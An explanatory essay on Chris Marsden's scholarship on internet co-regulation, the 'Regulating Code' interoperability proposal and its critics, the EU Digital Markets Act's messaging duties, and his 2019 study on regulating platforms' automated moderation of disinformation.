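# Chris Marsden on Co-Regulation and the Regulation of AI

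## Who is Chris Marsden, and what does he mean by co-regulation?

Christopher T. Marsden is a scholar of internet law and Professor of Artificial Intelligence, Technology and the Law at Monash University in Melbourne. He studies who should write and enforce the rules for online industries. He argues for co-regulation, in which companies may draft the detailed rules, since they often know the technology best, but a legislature or public regulator must approve those rules, monitor how they work and keep the power to replace them. Marsden developed the idea from studies of the bodies that rated video games, ran domain names and listed illegal web pages for blocking in the 2000s. He took it further with Ian Brown of the Oxford Internet Institute in "Regulating Code" (2013), and has since applied it to disinformation and the EU's AI Act.

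He began teaching and researching the subject in 1995, according to Monash Lens' *Christopher Marsden*. At the time, some lawyers still doubted that states could or should regulate the internet. In 2007, while at the University of Essex, he was first author of a study that RAND Europe, a policy research institute in Cambridge, led for the European Commission. The study shaped his later work more than any other project, and for it he interviewed many of the people who had founded or ran the internet's self-regulatory bodies. He was Professor of Law at Sussex from 2013 to 2022 and then moved to Monash, according to Internet Policy Review's *Christopher T. Marsden*.

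### One industry code under three regimes

Suppose companies selling premium-rate phone lines, which charge callers extra to enter a quiz or hear a horoscope, need a rule requiring them to tell callers the price before charging them. The rule could have the same wording under each of the three regimes below.

| | Self-regulation | Co-regulation | Statutory regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | The companies, or a body they set up | The companies, or a body they set up | A legislature or public regulator |
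| Who approves it? | The companies | A legislature or public regulator | A legislature or public regulator |
| Who enforces it? | The industry's body | The industry's body, while a public authority monitors it | A public regulator or the courts |
| Who can replace it? | The companies | A public authority, if the industry's rule fails | A legislature or public regulator |

The power in the last row of the middle column is the legislative backstop, a legal power to step in if the industry's own rules fail. Under co-regulation this power already exists, and a public body has the job of checking whether to use it. Under self-regulation a parliament can always intervene, but it has to pass a new law to do so.

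*Options for and Effectiveness of Internet Self- and Co-Regulation* (Marsden, Simmons and colleagues, 2008) describes a British example of the difference between co-regulation and self-regulation. ICSTIS, a co-regulatory body, policed premium-rate phone services, a market worth about £1.2 billion a year. It could fine a company up to £250,000 or bar it from the market. Ofcom, the public communications regulator, approved its budget and strategy and evaluated it every year. In 2004 the mobile phone networks announced their own code for adult content, and ICSTIS set up a subsidiary, the Independent Mobile Classification Board, to run the ratings. Although the subsidiary drew its board from ICSTIS, it was self-regulatory because it had no formal relationship with Ofcom, and nobody had carried out a formal independent evaluation of it.

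In *Quis custodiet ipsos custodies in the Internet* (Cave and Marsden, 2008), Marsden and the Warwick economist Jonathan Cave adopted the European institutions' definitions of co-regulation and self-regulation, which came from a 2003 agreement. (The Latin means "who will guard the guardians".) Co-regulation starts with a law that sets objectives and entrusts recognised parties, such as companies or charities, with meeting them. Those parties draft an agreement. The European Parliament and the Council may then suggest amendments, object to its entry into force, or ask the Commission to propose legislation instead. In self-regulation, the parties adopt guidelines among themselves, and the Commission reports on the practices it considers effective.

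The 2003 agreement also excludes both methods "where fundamental rights or important political options are at stake". This is awkward for the internet, where a list of blocked pages or a rule about user data affects free expression or privacy almost by definition. Marsden came to argue nearly the opposite, that private bodies were already making decisions about rights and co-regulation was a way for the state to regain a role in those decisions.

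### What the RAND Europe study found

The Commission wanted a coherent approach to self- and co-regulation for the years after 2007, and evidence officials could use to assess the likely effects of new rules. Marsden and seven co-authors, including Ian Brown, examined 21 organisations between June and September 2007. They deliberately chose a mixed group that included technical standards bodies, domain name registries, hotlines for reporting illegal content, rating schemes for games and films, a social network and a virtual world.

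Each case followed the same template: a short literature review, an interview with someone from the organisation and another with an outside stakeholder, and questions about transparency, independence, consultation and reform. An online survey received 316 replies across all the cases. Marsden and colleagues had two and a half days in total for each case, including writing, and called the results "snapshots".

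The researchers found that an organisation's budget depended less on its age than on its relationship to government and whether a market needed it in order to work. Co-regulators had legal backing for their claims on industry funds. The German youth-protection commission KJM, set up in 2003 after a school shooting in Erfurt and a perceived failure of self-regulation, was large and politically powerful. ATVOD, the voluntary British body for video on demand, had six members, few resources and only a virtual presence.

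Hardly anyone knew these bodies existed. Most people seemed to think they should report bad content to the police, a government regulator or their internet provider. Even the survey's volunteers struggled to answer questions about the bodies. Of the 19 who answered questions about the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, three thought they knew who its chief executive was. Two gave figures for its annual budget, one $200,000 and the other $5 million.

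Often the only means of enforcement were moral censure, expulsion, or the market ignoring the scheme. Marsden and colleagues warned against dismissing these, because work in a standards body depends on alliances, and a company that loses its reputation for good faith there can lose all its influence. But such penalties only affect companies that care about belonging. The interviewees all came from successful companies, and those who knew the wider industry stressed that many internet firms had neither the resources nor the incentive to do more than the minimum.

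The researchers concluded that innovation had flourished without state compulsion in several areas, including copyright licences and social networks. But they thought that governments could not leave intellectual property, free expression, crime and privacy to self-regulation without continually reviewing the public interest.

### The 2011 book and its scale

Marsden's *Internet Co-Regulation* (Cambridge University Press, 2011) is a shorter, more argumentative book based on this work. He argues that co-regulation has become the defining feature of the internet in Europe. He opens the book by asking, "Is Internet regulation a paradigm of constitutionally responsive co-regulation?"

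"Constitutional" has two senses here. The procedural sense covers whether a regulator gives people a fair hearing, follows due process, stays independent of the firms it regulates, lets interested parties take part and works in the open. The substantive sense covers the rights that internet regulation can damage or protect, above all privacy and free expression. Together they make up what Marsden means by legitimacy, a regulator's claim to be obeyed. A regulator could meet one standard and fail the other, for example by following due process but blocking lawful speech, or by respecting speech but letting its funders choose its board.

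"Responsive" comes from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, whose 1992 book pictured regulation as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion and moves up to harsher measures only when firms fail to comply. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black later argued that regulators should also respond to how firms think and operate, to the surrounding institutions, and to how well the regulators' own tools are working. Marsden used this approach, which the index to his *Internet Co-Regulation* lists as "really really responsive regulation", to judge internet regulators on their own terms instead of against an ideal borrowed from offline industries.

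Marsden classified his cases using twelve types of self- and co-regulation, ranging from almost no state involvement to a great deal. He called this the "Beaufort scale", after the scale for wind strength. Five of the bodies he studied show its range.

| Body | How it worked | Marsden's type |
|---|---|---|
| Second Life | A virtual world governed by its owner's terms of service and by residents themselves | "Pure" unenforced self-regulation |
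| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Volunteers who agree internet standards on open mailing lists, with no formal membership | Self-regulation standardised after the fact |
| Pan European Game Information (PEGI) | Age ratings for video games, which publishers pay for; a government advisory board but no legal force | Sanctioned (officially endorsed) self-regulation |
| ICANN | A California non-profit that coordinates domain names worldwide, under the supervision of the US Department of Commerce at the time | Approved compulsory co-regulation |
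| Nominet | The registry for UK domain names | Independent mandated body with a stakeholder forum |

Having so many types is most clearly useful in the middle of the scale. PEGI's ratings had no legal force, but governments advised PEGI and the Commission helped fund its online branch. The RAND team had described this arrangement as co-regulatory policy making with self-regulatory implementation. Calling it simply "self-regulation" would hide the governments' role. Marsden classed the online branch separately, as compulsory co-regulation.

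Sorting organisations into the twelve types still depends on judgement. In 2008 Marsden and colleagues noted Nominet's reputation as an "exemplar" of non-profit self-regulation, but in 2011 Marsden placed it at the co-regulatory end of his scale. Cave and Marsden had described the types as a work in progress that needed testing against real organisations.

### Potemkin regulators

Marsden argues for more state involvement partly because some bodies only look like regulators. He calls them Potemkin regulators, after the sham villages that Prince Potemkin is supposed to have put up to impress Catherine the Great. Such a body has a name and perhaps a published code, but it lacks the resources, functions or substance to regulate anything. Cave and Marsden mentioned that one can arise when members lose interest or when an industry sets up a scheme to head off legislation.

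They also explained more exactly why such bodies persist, using a small game adapted from earlier work by Ashby and colleagues. Two firms belong to a self-regulatory body, and each decides whether to follow its code. If both follow it, each gains 1, for instance from the industry's better reputation. If neither does, both get 0. If only one follows it, that firm bears the cost and gets −1, while the other benefits from the reputation for free and gets 2. Each firm therefore does better by ignoring the code, whatever its rival does, and both get 0. But both would prefer that everyone complied, so they have a reason to give their body real powers.

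If compliance costs more, so that each firm ends up at −1 even when both comply, the firms no longer have any reason to strengthen the body. It survives but is weak and largely ignored, and Cave and Marsden call it "hollow". Their examples are trustmarks, the seals that online shops display to show good faith, and a scheme under which websites labelled their own content for parents' filters.

A government can change the first game by promising to impose statutory regulation unless every firm complies. A firm that ignores the code while its rival follows it now gets 0 instead of 2, because the resulting law removes its advantage. Following the code becomes the best reply to a rival who follows it, so the legislative backstop can secure compliance without being used. But two firms that each expect the other to cheat will still both cheat. And if compliance costs too much, the threat has no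 effect and the government has to legislate.

In the 2011 book, Marsden found Potemkin regulators especially common in child protection and internet gambling. He thought them worse than useless, because government gives up a function in the belief that another body is performing it, and that body does so "inadequately, incompetently and at a cost to themselves, governments and consumers".

Effective self-regulation raised problems too. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline for child sexual abuse images, first sent internet providers notices about individual items and later drew up a blocklist. By 2007 BT and other providers were filtering against the list for more than 90% of home users. Marsden and colleagues reported claims of success, including that the hotline had driven such material off British servers, but also "serious recurring issues" about free expression and access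 to justice. The police minister had warned that the list might become mandatory if providers did not adopt it voluntarily. A charity was therefore deciding what most British households could open, and the government was pressing providers to use its list without having passed a law. The state was already involved, but informally, so a court or parliament would find it hard to examine what it had done.

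Marsden would address both kinds of failure by making the state's role formal. An approval procedure would give the public someone to hold responsible, and regular monitoring would expose a body that does nothing. He also thinks that without this pressure, industry would not take the rights of consumers and other outsiders seriously enough. He does not recommend direct statutory regulation in every case, because industry bodies can bring expertise, speed and lower public costs. He presents co-regulation as an alternative to the "binary choice" between no regulation and state regulation.

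### How strong is the evidence?

Reviewers generally welcomed the book. Martina Gillen praised Marsden for a "pragmatic and reasoned solution" to a debate with too few options. In *Lawyers and Cyberspace*, Gillen (2012) later based a more general theory of internet regulation on his work and Chris Reed's. A review from Australia was also admiring, particularly of how Marsden had brought the internet into mainstream regulatory theory, but it contained two objections to his central argument.

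One criticism was that Marsden had promised to identify which regulatory practices succeed but did not clearly explain how he measured success, and that his conclusions did not always connect to the case studies. This seems right, and the problem goes back to the RAND study. Its final report, also titled *Options for and Effectiveness of Internet Self- and Co-Regulation*, gives no final judgment on how the organisations performed relative to one another. The sample was not suited to such a judgment either, because the cases were largely examples of best practice, as Cave and Marsden acknowledged. This kind of evidence can show how a scheme works and where it is under strain, but not that co-regulated bodies protect the public better than self-regulated ones.

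ICSTIS shows how hard it is to judge whether co-regulation works. It had money, powers to fine and an annual review by Ofcom, yet frauds in phone and text voting took place in the market it policed. The index to Marsden's *Internet Co-Regulation* records that the broadcaster GMTV received a penalty over one such scandal. Someone who measures success by prevention will count this as a failure of co-regulation, though it may count as a success if the measure is accountability.

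The reviewer's other objection was that Australia's experience justified less optimism than Marsden's. Australia had relied on mixtures of industry codes and public oversight since the late 1980s and early 1990s, notably in broadcasting and telecommunications. The reviewer did not name a scheme that had failed or explain why it had, and conceded that Marsden never offered co-regulation as a cure for everything. The objection is little more than a caution, but Cave and Marsden had already given some reasons to take it seriously. Established firms can use a rule-making body to keep out competitors, and under co-regulation they may be able to enlist the government's support.

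In *The Regulated End of Internet Law* (2020), Marsden looked back at three positions on internet regulation from 1997. Some people had wanted the internet's pioneers to regulate themselves, established media and telecoms interests had wanted state regulation, and others had thought state involvement inevitable but wanted it to be flexible and to respect human rights. He identified the third position with co-regulation, and judged that co-regulation "appears to be supplanting" self-regulation. That claim is about which approach governments are choosing, and doesn't answer the Australian reviewer's question about how to measure success.

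## What did "Regulating Code" propose, and what did its critics say?

Marsden's 2011 book was mostly about who should write the rules for online industries. Two years later, in *Regulating Code*, Brown and Marsden (2013) argued that the rules should govern code, meaning the software, hardware and protocols that shape what people can do online. Brown is a computer scientist, and he and Marsden wanted lawmakers to understand the technology well enough to influence its design.

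The American law professors Joel Reidenberg and Lawrence Lessig had argued in the late 1990s that code is a kind of regulation. People can still break a law against copying films if they are willing to risk the penalty, but a digital lock stops most people from copying a film at all, even where copyright law would allow it. Whoever designs the lock has made a rule, usually without anyone outside the company having a say in it. Brown and Marsden accepted this and added that governments can regulate the designers by supporting technical standards, choosing which software to buy, or ordering a company to change its product.

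*Regulating Code* argues that neither law nor code would achieve much alone. Its first chapter, *Mapping the Hard Cases* (2013), uses spam as an example. A ban on unsolicited email does little for most people unless companies elsewhere in the network also filter spam. Code also has limits. When French courts wanted Yahoo to block French users from material that was illegal in France, expert witnesses estimated that blocking would be about 70% effective, and one later retracted the estimate.

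### The five cases

The "hard cases" in the book are privacy, copyright, censorship, social networks and the way internet providers manage traffic. Brown and Marsden left out search engines because that case depended too much on antitrust action in Brussels and Washington. For each case they described the technology's social effects and the rights at stake, then the type of code and where in the network it operated. They then asked which companies, officials and user groups had influenced policy, and finished with the outcome. A good outcome had to work technically and be legitimate, which included respecting human rights.

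Privacy law mostly governed how organisations handled personal data, and legislators using this approach could not keep up with the technology. Brown and Marsden favoured "privacy by design", which means building protections into a system from the start.

In the copyright chapter, Brown and Marsden warn against regulating code badly. Governments had legally protected digital locks, and some had made internet providers police their customers, with penalties ranging from warning letters to disconnection. According to Hughes's *The end of the wild, wild Net*, Brown and Marsden thought that American and European legislators had gone wrong by "regulating the machine" instead of looking at how people and markets behaved once copying cost almost nothing.

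Censorship is an awkward case for Marsden's argument, because formal state approval can make a blocklist more accountable but can also make it longer. European governments were moving from voluntary blocking by internet providers to schemes that the state approved and audited, which is close to what he had recommended. But as blocking became mandatory, its targets widened from child abuse images to hate speech, extreme speech and then copyright infringement. Brown and Marsden saw significant new dangers for free expression in this.

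Internet providers were installing equipment that could inspect, filter and prioritise traffic. Brown and Marsden worried that they were doing this without any oversight of privacy or free expression. They also found advanced examples of regulatory capture in telecoms, where regulators had come to serve the companies they were supposed to control.

Users of social networks did some of the regulating themselves by rating and labelling content and choosing whom to trust. Brown and Marsden found that this worked poorly once a company had a commercial reason to weaken privacy for the benefit of advertisers. Users could not easily see the company's policies, or leave if they disliked them.

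Official regulators had not made up for this. In SCL's *Regulating Code* (2013), an article based on the book, the two authors complained that Facebook could choose among 27 national data regulators in Europe and had picked Ireland's. The Irish office had lost its expert staff after moving from Dublin to a small town in 2006. It did audit Facebook in 2012 and insisted on changes on at least nine counts. In the US, Facebook and Google had both agreed to 20 years of privacy audits.

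Privacy audits did not affect Facebook's control over who could connect to it. In January 2013 the Russian search company Yandex launched an app for searching social networks, and Facebook cut off the app's access to its data within three hours. Facebook also stopped Twitter's video app Vine and the messaging app Voxer from using its "Find Friends" feature.

### Prosumer law

Brown and Marsden called their remedy "prosumer law", after internet users who both produce and consume. Their argument starts with network effects. A social network becomes more useful to each member as more of that member's friends join, so people tend to pick the one that is already biggest, even if a newcomer has a better product. Brown and Marsden thought such markets tip towards a single firm, and they were already calling Facebook's monopoly "durable".

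Competition law can punish a dominant firm for abusing its position, but only after the abuse, and often after years in court. "Regulating Code" called the European case against Microsoft "brutally extended". It warned that if regulators ignore a technology early on, it can grow until they cannot control it. The book was also critical of the essential facilities doctrine, under which a court can make a dominant firm share something its rivals cannot do without. Somebody has to bring a case first, and the Chicago school of economics, which is sceptical of antitrust intervention, had reduced the doctrine to a minimum.

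"Regulating Code" proposed that competition authorities impose interoperability duties on dominant social networks without first having to prove an abuse. Interoperability means that rival services can exchange data and work together. A dominant network might have to publish the technical interfaces that outside software needs, connect with rival networks as phone companies do, or carry rivals' content. American regulators had set a precedent when they attached conditions to AOL's merger with Time Warner because they feared that AOL would dominate instant messaging.

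Brown and Marsden said they would rather change a company's code than fine the company or break it up. Google, for instance, let websites leave its search results but did not let them refuse particular uses of their pages. In their SCL article, they argued that Google could fix this with a fairly trivial change to its software. They also wanted user groups to take part before companies designed or introduced new technologies of control, which links prosumer law to co-regulation.

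### Leaving Facebook

Suppose a woman has 200 friends on Facebook and wants to move to a small network that collects less data about her. Without help from the law, she leaves behind her photos, posts and friends. A right to data portability lets her take the photos and posts, but her friends are still on Facebook and cannot see them there. All 200 might be happier on the new network, but none of them wants to move first.

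Under an interoperability duty, Facebook would have to exchange posts and messages with a small new network. A user could leave Facebook while her friends stayed, and they would still see each other's posts. The new network would only need to persuade her to join, not everyone she knows. Brown and Marsden therefore thought portability was not enough and wanted interoperability as well, "to permit exit".

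It would take some work, because the two companies would have to agree on how to identify users, how to format posts and who may see them. A friend who shared a photo with her would also be sending it to a second company that the friend never chose.

### Capture, churn and cost

The sharpest criticism came from Adam Thierer, an American writer on technology policy who prefers markets to government mandates. He praised the case studies but rejected the policy that Brown and Marsden based on them. He thought they acknowledged the danger of regulatory capture but then proposed giving regulators more power, on the assumption that better officials would resist lobbying. He argued that capture in communications and media has always grown in proportion to the amount of law, so the remedy is less law.

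In *Mapping the Hard Cases*, Brown and Marsden call the potential for capture "an essential insight" and acknowledge an argument that governments had failed in internet regulation as much as markets had. To address this, they proposed letting user groups and engineers into discussions that officials and companies had kept to themselves. But the same chapter describes how this had gone poorly at ICANN, which coordinates domain names, and at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, where many observers thought civil society had little influence. Thierer could reasonably reply that a weak safeguard will not prevent capture. He could also cite Marsden's 2018 article *Prosumer law and network platform regulation*, which goes back to the railways and telegraphs of the 1840s and says that governments had regulated network platforms for hundreds of years, "generally unsuccessfully".

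The authors' better reply is that code is still regulated when governments leave it alone. They noted that Google and its competitors already regulated one another's code by setting terms for the use of their interfaces and patents.

Thierer also thought they had given up on competition too early. MySpace had risen and collapsed within a few years, and the iPhone and Android had displaced Nokia and Motorola, which led the phone market in 2007. Later events partly support Brown and Marsden. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) still lists Facebook and Instagram, which have the same owner, as gatekeeper services, meaning that businesses depend on them to reach customers. But the list also includes TikTok, which grew to that size without a law making Facebook connect with it.

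Thierer argued that nobody can know in advance how much interoperability is best, and that a mandate prevents companies from finding out by experiment. He credited closed systems with producing the iPhone. He also argued that a mandate might entrench the leading firm by encouraging everyone to settle on one platform. For example, he thought the Kingsbury Commitment, an early deal under which AT&T connected independent phone companies to its network, had helped AT&T gain control of the industry.

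Brown and Marsden had conceded that mandated interoperability is "neither necessary in all cases nor necessarily desirable". They aimed their proposal at dominant firms, which weakens the objection somewhat, since smaller companies could still experiment with closed products. But they said relatively little about what a mandate would cost, or how a regulator would know it had gone too far.

Mira Burri, a law scholar at the University of Bern, was much more sympathetic to the book but agreed with Thierer on this point. She also found the cases thin, because each covers a complex subject in about 20 pages and may leave out counter-arguments. Powell (2013), in *Book Review*, similarly thought the book compressed too much and did not sustain its strong claims about human rights throughout. However, comparing five fields showed that users' rights kept losing to corporate and security interests,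 a pattern that a longer study of one field would have missed.

Burri doubted the value of multistakeholder bodies, in which user groups sit alongside governments and companies. These bodies had produced few results, and critics questioned their democratic legitimacy and accountability. Brown and Marsden had raised much the same doubts in their first chapter, but still gave such groups a central role in prosumer law.

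She also objected that they treated human rights as a block, although rights often conflict. The first chapter does sort types of regulation by whether they are based on human rights or economics, and it puts free expression in the same column as child protection blocking. The censorship chapter shows that these two can conflict, so the authors knew about such conflicts, but prosumer law would still need a way to settle them. In the Facebook example, the woman's freedom to leave conflicts with her friend's interest in keeping a photo away from the new company.

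### Messaging under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act, in force since November 2022, puts part of the proposal into practice. It sets out duties in advance for gatekeepers, and Article 7 requires a gatekeeper's messaging service to work with any rival service that asks. The Commission's reasons resemble Brown and Marsden's. It argued that markets tip and that enforcement after the event cannot deal with this alone. The resemblance does not show that the book influenced the law, and the Commission traces its proposal to encouragement from the European Parliament and the Council and to an expert group's conclusions. Brown did contribute to the debate. *Interoperability as a tool for competition regulation* (Brown, 2020) examined duties of this kind a month before the Commission published its proposal.

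Article 7 currently applies only to Meta, for WhatsApp and Messenger. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), Meta published its terms for connecting to WhatsApp in March 2024, and the first two outside apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, launched in November 2025. Both came from start-ups, while various existing messaging companies had expressed interest but not connected. Stan (2026) reported in *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app* that WhatsApp opened its group chats to other apps in December 2026, with one small partner, Balsio. Voice and video calls are due in September 2027.

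A person who leaves WhatsApp can therefore keep her contacts only by switching to one of a few little-known apps. Real Instituto Elcano (2026) pointed out in May that a Signal user in Europe still could not message a friend on WhatsApp. The law requires Meta to let rival companies connect to WhatsApp, but it leaves the choice to those companies, and they may not want to connect.

These are modest results for a remedy that Brown, Marsden and Nicholls call "effective" in *Ex Ante Interoperability Regulation for Competitive Digital Markets* (2025). They fit Thierer's doubt that regulators can foresee what a market needs, but they fit his fear of entrenchment less well, since the duty brought two new companies into the market. Demand also depends on the kind of interoperability. The European Commission found that Apple received 102 requests between May and December 2025 under a separate duty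 to open up operating systems. Apple's 2026 compliance report counted 22 requests that had led to a solution.

Article 7 does not help the woman leaving Facebook, because it does not cover social networks. Another part of the law lets her transfer her posts, which Brown and Marsden considered inadequate on its own. In April 2026 the European Commission decided it was too early to extend the messaging duty to social networks. An outside study had found greater technical difficulties there and limited demand, and the Commission wanted more experience with messaging first. *DMA@2 Towards Stronger Governance and Evaluation* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, had also found no need for an extension. The digital rights group EFF disagreed, and its *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up* (2026) gives almost the same example, of a user who wants better privacy without losing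 touch with friends. The technical difficulties are a stronger reason to wait than the limited demand, which is hard to interpret because most people have never had the option.

The evidence on capture is mixed. The Commission fined Apple and Meta in 2025, which a captured regulator would probably not have done, and some gatekeepers have argued for abolishing the law. But the Commission enforces the law mainly through continuing talks with the gatekeepers. Although it holds public workshops on compliance, companies, civil society groups and academics have called for the process to be much more transparent. Brown and Marsden had wanted to open up this kind of closed dialogue between business and government.

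Regulating in advance has not been quick either. More than three years passed between the Commission's proposal and Meta's first duties, and another 20 months before any outside app worked with WhatsApp. Competition law has sometimes been faster. In December 2025 the Commission opened a case about Meta's exclusion of rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp. Six months later it ordered Meta to give them free access within five working days while the case continued, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). Meta said it would appeal. The Commission had not used this emergency power since 2019, so Brown and Marsden's complaint that competition law is slow still usually holds.

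## How should the law treat platforms that use AI against disinformation?

Interoperability gives people a way to leave a platform, but those who stay still depend on its decisions about their posts and accounts. By 2018 platforms were using software to make many of these decisions, and governments worried about election interference wanted them to automate more. In *Regulating disinformation with artificial intelligence*, Marsden and Meyer (2019) advised the European Parliament not to encourage more automation unless users also got strong rights to human review and appeal.

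### The 2019 study

Two members of the Parliament, Isabela Adinolfi from Italy and Stelios Kouloglou from Greece, requested the study, according to Mihalis Kritikos, who managed it. They wanted to know how automated measures against disinformation affected free expression, democracy and media pluralism (the range of independent sources and viewpoints available to people). European elections were due in May 2019.

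Marsden and Trisha Meyer, a media scholar in Brussels, reviewed the literature, mapped existing policies and technologies, and interviewed ten experts. The experts included policy staff from Google and Twitter, campaigners for consumers and digital rights, and David Kaye, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression. Marsden and Meyer did not test any software themselves. The independent reviewer, Ian Brown, was likely to be sympathetic because he regularly co-wrote with Marsden.

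They used "disinformation" to mean false or misleading information that people make and spread to cause public harm or for profit. Misinformation is information that is false by mistake. They used "AI" as shorthand for automated content recognition, software trained to identify suspect content or accounts. The term covered both finding such material and deciding what to do about it.

Marsden and Meyer thought the evidence of large-scale harm in Europe was still inconclusive. Madeleine de Cock Buning, who chaired the European Commission's expert group on disinformation, had argued that fake news had little direct effect in France and Italy beyond reinforcing what some people already believed. But Marsden and Meyer thought that if disinformation was growing, leaving it alone would also erode people's rights to information and expression.

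### Why they expected mistakes

A sentence can have several conflicting meanings, and software at the time often missed the cultural or political context that would show which one the writer meant. Images and video were harder still. Marsden and Meyer took their example from a joke on Reddit about software that could not tell fried chicken from a labradoodle. They thought software was better at finding bots, which are accounts run by programs.

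Facebook said that AI, rather than users, had detected 98.5% of the fake accounts it removed and 99.5% of the terrorist material, but only 38% of the hate speech. Marsden and Meyer pointed out that nobody had audited these figures. The figures also don't measure how often the AI was wrong, only how much of the removed material it found before users did. If the software removes a real person's account as fake and nobody corrects the error, that removal counts towards the 98.5%.

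Even an accurate detector can suspend a lot of real people. Suppose 50,000 of a platform's million accounts are bots, and its software catches 95% of the bots but also flags 1% of the real users. It will suspend 47,500 bots and 9,500 people, so one suspension in six will be a mistake.

Platforms employed human moderators too, but many were low-paid contractors who did not know the culture they were judging. Platforms also had more reason to advertise how much they had removed than how much of it they had removed wrongly and put back. In a January 2019 interview for Euronews' *How can Europe tackle fake news in the digital age?*, Marsden said that companies would praise AI because it cost less than hiring enough people. He wanted Europeans with training in journalism and human rights law to judge the cases that software flagged, but expected platforms to pay for this only if governments forced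 them to.

The technical findings are dated, because current models handle context, images and many languages far better than the software of 2018. But AI has also made convincing fake text and video much easier to produce. *Addressing Misinformation and Disinformation* (Meese and Tan, 2026) describes growing concern about this and numerous new laws in response. Better software should make fewer mistakes, but it does not settle who should decide whether a political claim is lawful, and Marsden and Meyer did not want to leave that decision to the platforms.

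### One suspended account, six options

A man in Ghent who is campaigning to keep a local hospital open might post the same appeal in 60 community groups in the week before an election, and the platform's software might suspend him as a bot. Marsden and Meyer set out six options for regulating such software, and how he would fare depends on which one applies.

| Option | Who sets the rule? | Who hears his appeal? | Who can punish the platform? |
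|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Status quo | The platform, in its terms of service | The platform, if it allows appeals | Nobody, unless it breaks an existing law |
| 1. Non-audited self-regulation | Platforms, in a shared code | The platform | Nobody |
| 2. Audited self-regulation | Platforms, in a shared code | The platform, while an auditor checks its general record | Nobody, though a bad audit may embarrass it |
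| 3. Formal self-regulator | A self-regulator, under principles agreed with EU institutions | The self-regulator | The self-regulator, which can expel it |
| 4. Co-regulation | Industry, in a code that a parliament or regulator approves | An independent adjudicator | A regulator with statutory powers, including the power to replace the code |
| 5. Statutory regulation | A public regulator, which licenses moderation systems | A tribunal, with review by the courts | The public regulator |

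Under option 0 the man depends on the platform's terms of service, which vary between platforms. Before Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum, for example, Google refused all related adverts while Facebook refused only foreign ones. Joe McNamee of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Marsden and Meyer that terms of service let everyone avoid asking whether a post is illegal. The platform can delete it easily, the person who posted it escapes the police, and the police have fewer reports to deal with.

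Marsden and Meyer ranked option 1 lowest. Platforms would coordinate with governments and report on themselves, which could hold off legislation. But nobody would check the reports, and a company could stay out of the scheme without penalty. The scheme could become another of Marsden's Potemkin regulators, and the man would be no better protected than under option 0.

Option 2 adds an auditor, but the platform could ignore a finding that it corrects too few of its mistakes. Marsden and Meyer called the lack of a penalty "often a fatal failing", and knew of no satisfactory example of audited self-regulation on the internet without formal regulation behind it. The Global Network Initiative, in which technology companies accept outside assessment of their human rights commitments, claimed to provide such audits, but Marsden and Meyer thought its annual reports gave too little detail. Monique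 Goyens, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, told them that she had watched self-regulation for more than thirty years and had "not seen much that has worked".

A formal self-regulator, as in option 3, could at least hear the man's appeal. Marsden and Meyer's model for this was PEGI, the video game ratings body. PEGI had classified about 30,000 games, a tiny fraction of the number of decisions a large platform makes about accounts. Expelling a platform would also have little effect if it did not care about membership.

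Co-regulation would give social media users a right to an independent adjudicator. Marsden and Meyer compared social media accounts to domain names, which a registry cannot take from their owners without a formal process. They warned that governments often end up replacing co-regulation with direct regulation, as happened with video on demand.

In 2018 Marsden had proposed something closer to option 5, a merged regulator called "OffData" that would combine responsibilities for elections, data protection, advertising and communications. Marsden and Meyer rejected the idea in their study for the Parliament. They thought existing regulators could coordinate without merging, and could not see what a single regulator of disinformation would achieve without directly censoring organisations that did not conform.

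### Human review, appeal and audit

Under any option, Marsden and Meyer wanted independent appeals and audits as soon as feasible. They said platforms should publish detailed policies, notify people of decisions against them and report regularly, including on automated removals. They also wanted data on how much legitimate content platforms restore after an appeal.

They thought transparency alone would achieve little, because a user who dislikes what a platform discloses can still only accept its terms or leave. Their stronger proposal was replicability, meaning that an auditor would rerun the algorithm the platform was using at the time on the same data and check that it gave the same result. This could show that the platform had described its system honestly, but not that it was right to suspend the man in Ghent, because a faulty detector can repeat its mistake when it is rerun.

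They were less clear about when a human should step in. They suggested the principle that no platform should suspend an account without human intervention to correct for false positives. Elsewhere they accepted that platforms could suspend bots at scale, provided that users could appeal and someone audited the process. In the example above, the first rule would require a person to check 57,000 accounts before any suspension. The second would require checks only when somebody complained, which is far less work, but the campaigner would be unable to post in the week when he most needs his account.

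Marsden and Meyer thought that supporting independent media and teaching people to judge sources were better remedies for disinformation than moderation. They would rather platforms label where information came from than quietly push it down the feed, and they wanted users to be able to see how their feeds worked and change them.

### Was legislation premature?

Marsden and Meyer supported more state involvement in their assessment of the options than in their recommendations. They judged that options 4 and 5 protected fundamental rights better and would last longer. They rated option 5 highly because it could bring online election advertising under rules like those that already applied offline. They also thought co-regulation was more likely than self-regulation to guarantee human oversight of AI. Yet they concluded that legislation "may be premature and potentially hazardous" for free expression.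 They supported Kaye's proposed "social media council", which would hear appeals from across the industry, but thought it fitted best under option 3.

Marsden and Meyer had some good reasons for caution. Little independent research existed on either the harm or the platforms' tools, so a detailed law might have fixed the wrong problem. Kaye was also concerned that countries such as Malaysia and Bangladesh had passed laws treating opposition speech as disinformation. But Marsden and Meyer also focused on options 1 to 3 because they thought the others were less likely to be adopted. That political forecast didn't show which option was best, and it did not hold up for long. According to *The Role of the European Union in Protecting Democracy through Legislation*, the EU has gradually turned to binding law to protect democracy since 2020.

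Marsden and Meyer were bolder outside the study. Marsden told Euronews that co-regulation means telling companies, "you will do X or we will do Y". In SCL's *How can the law regulate removal of fake news?* (2019), published a month before the final study, he and Meyer wrote that they favoured co-regulation and again described it as a threat of government action. This is looser than Marsden's usual definition, because a threat to legislate involves neither approval nor monitoring.

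In *Platform values and democratic elections*, Marsden, Meyer and Brown (2020) restored both requirements, while letting companies develop their own ways of regulating users, separately or together. The article therefore looks more like a fuller statement of what Marsden already believed than a change of mind. Marsden, Meyer and Brown did not want governments, the EU or the companies to regulate alone.

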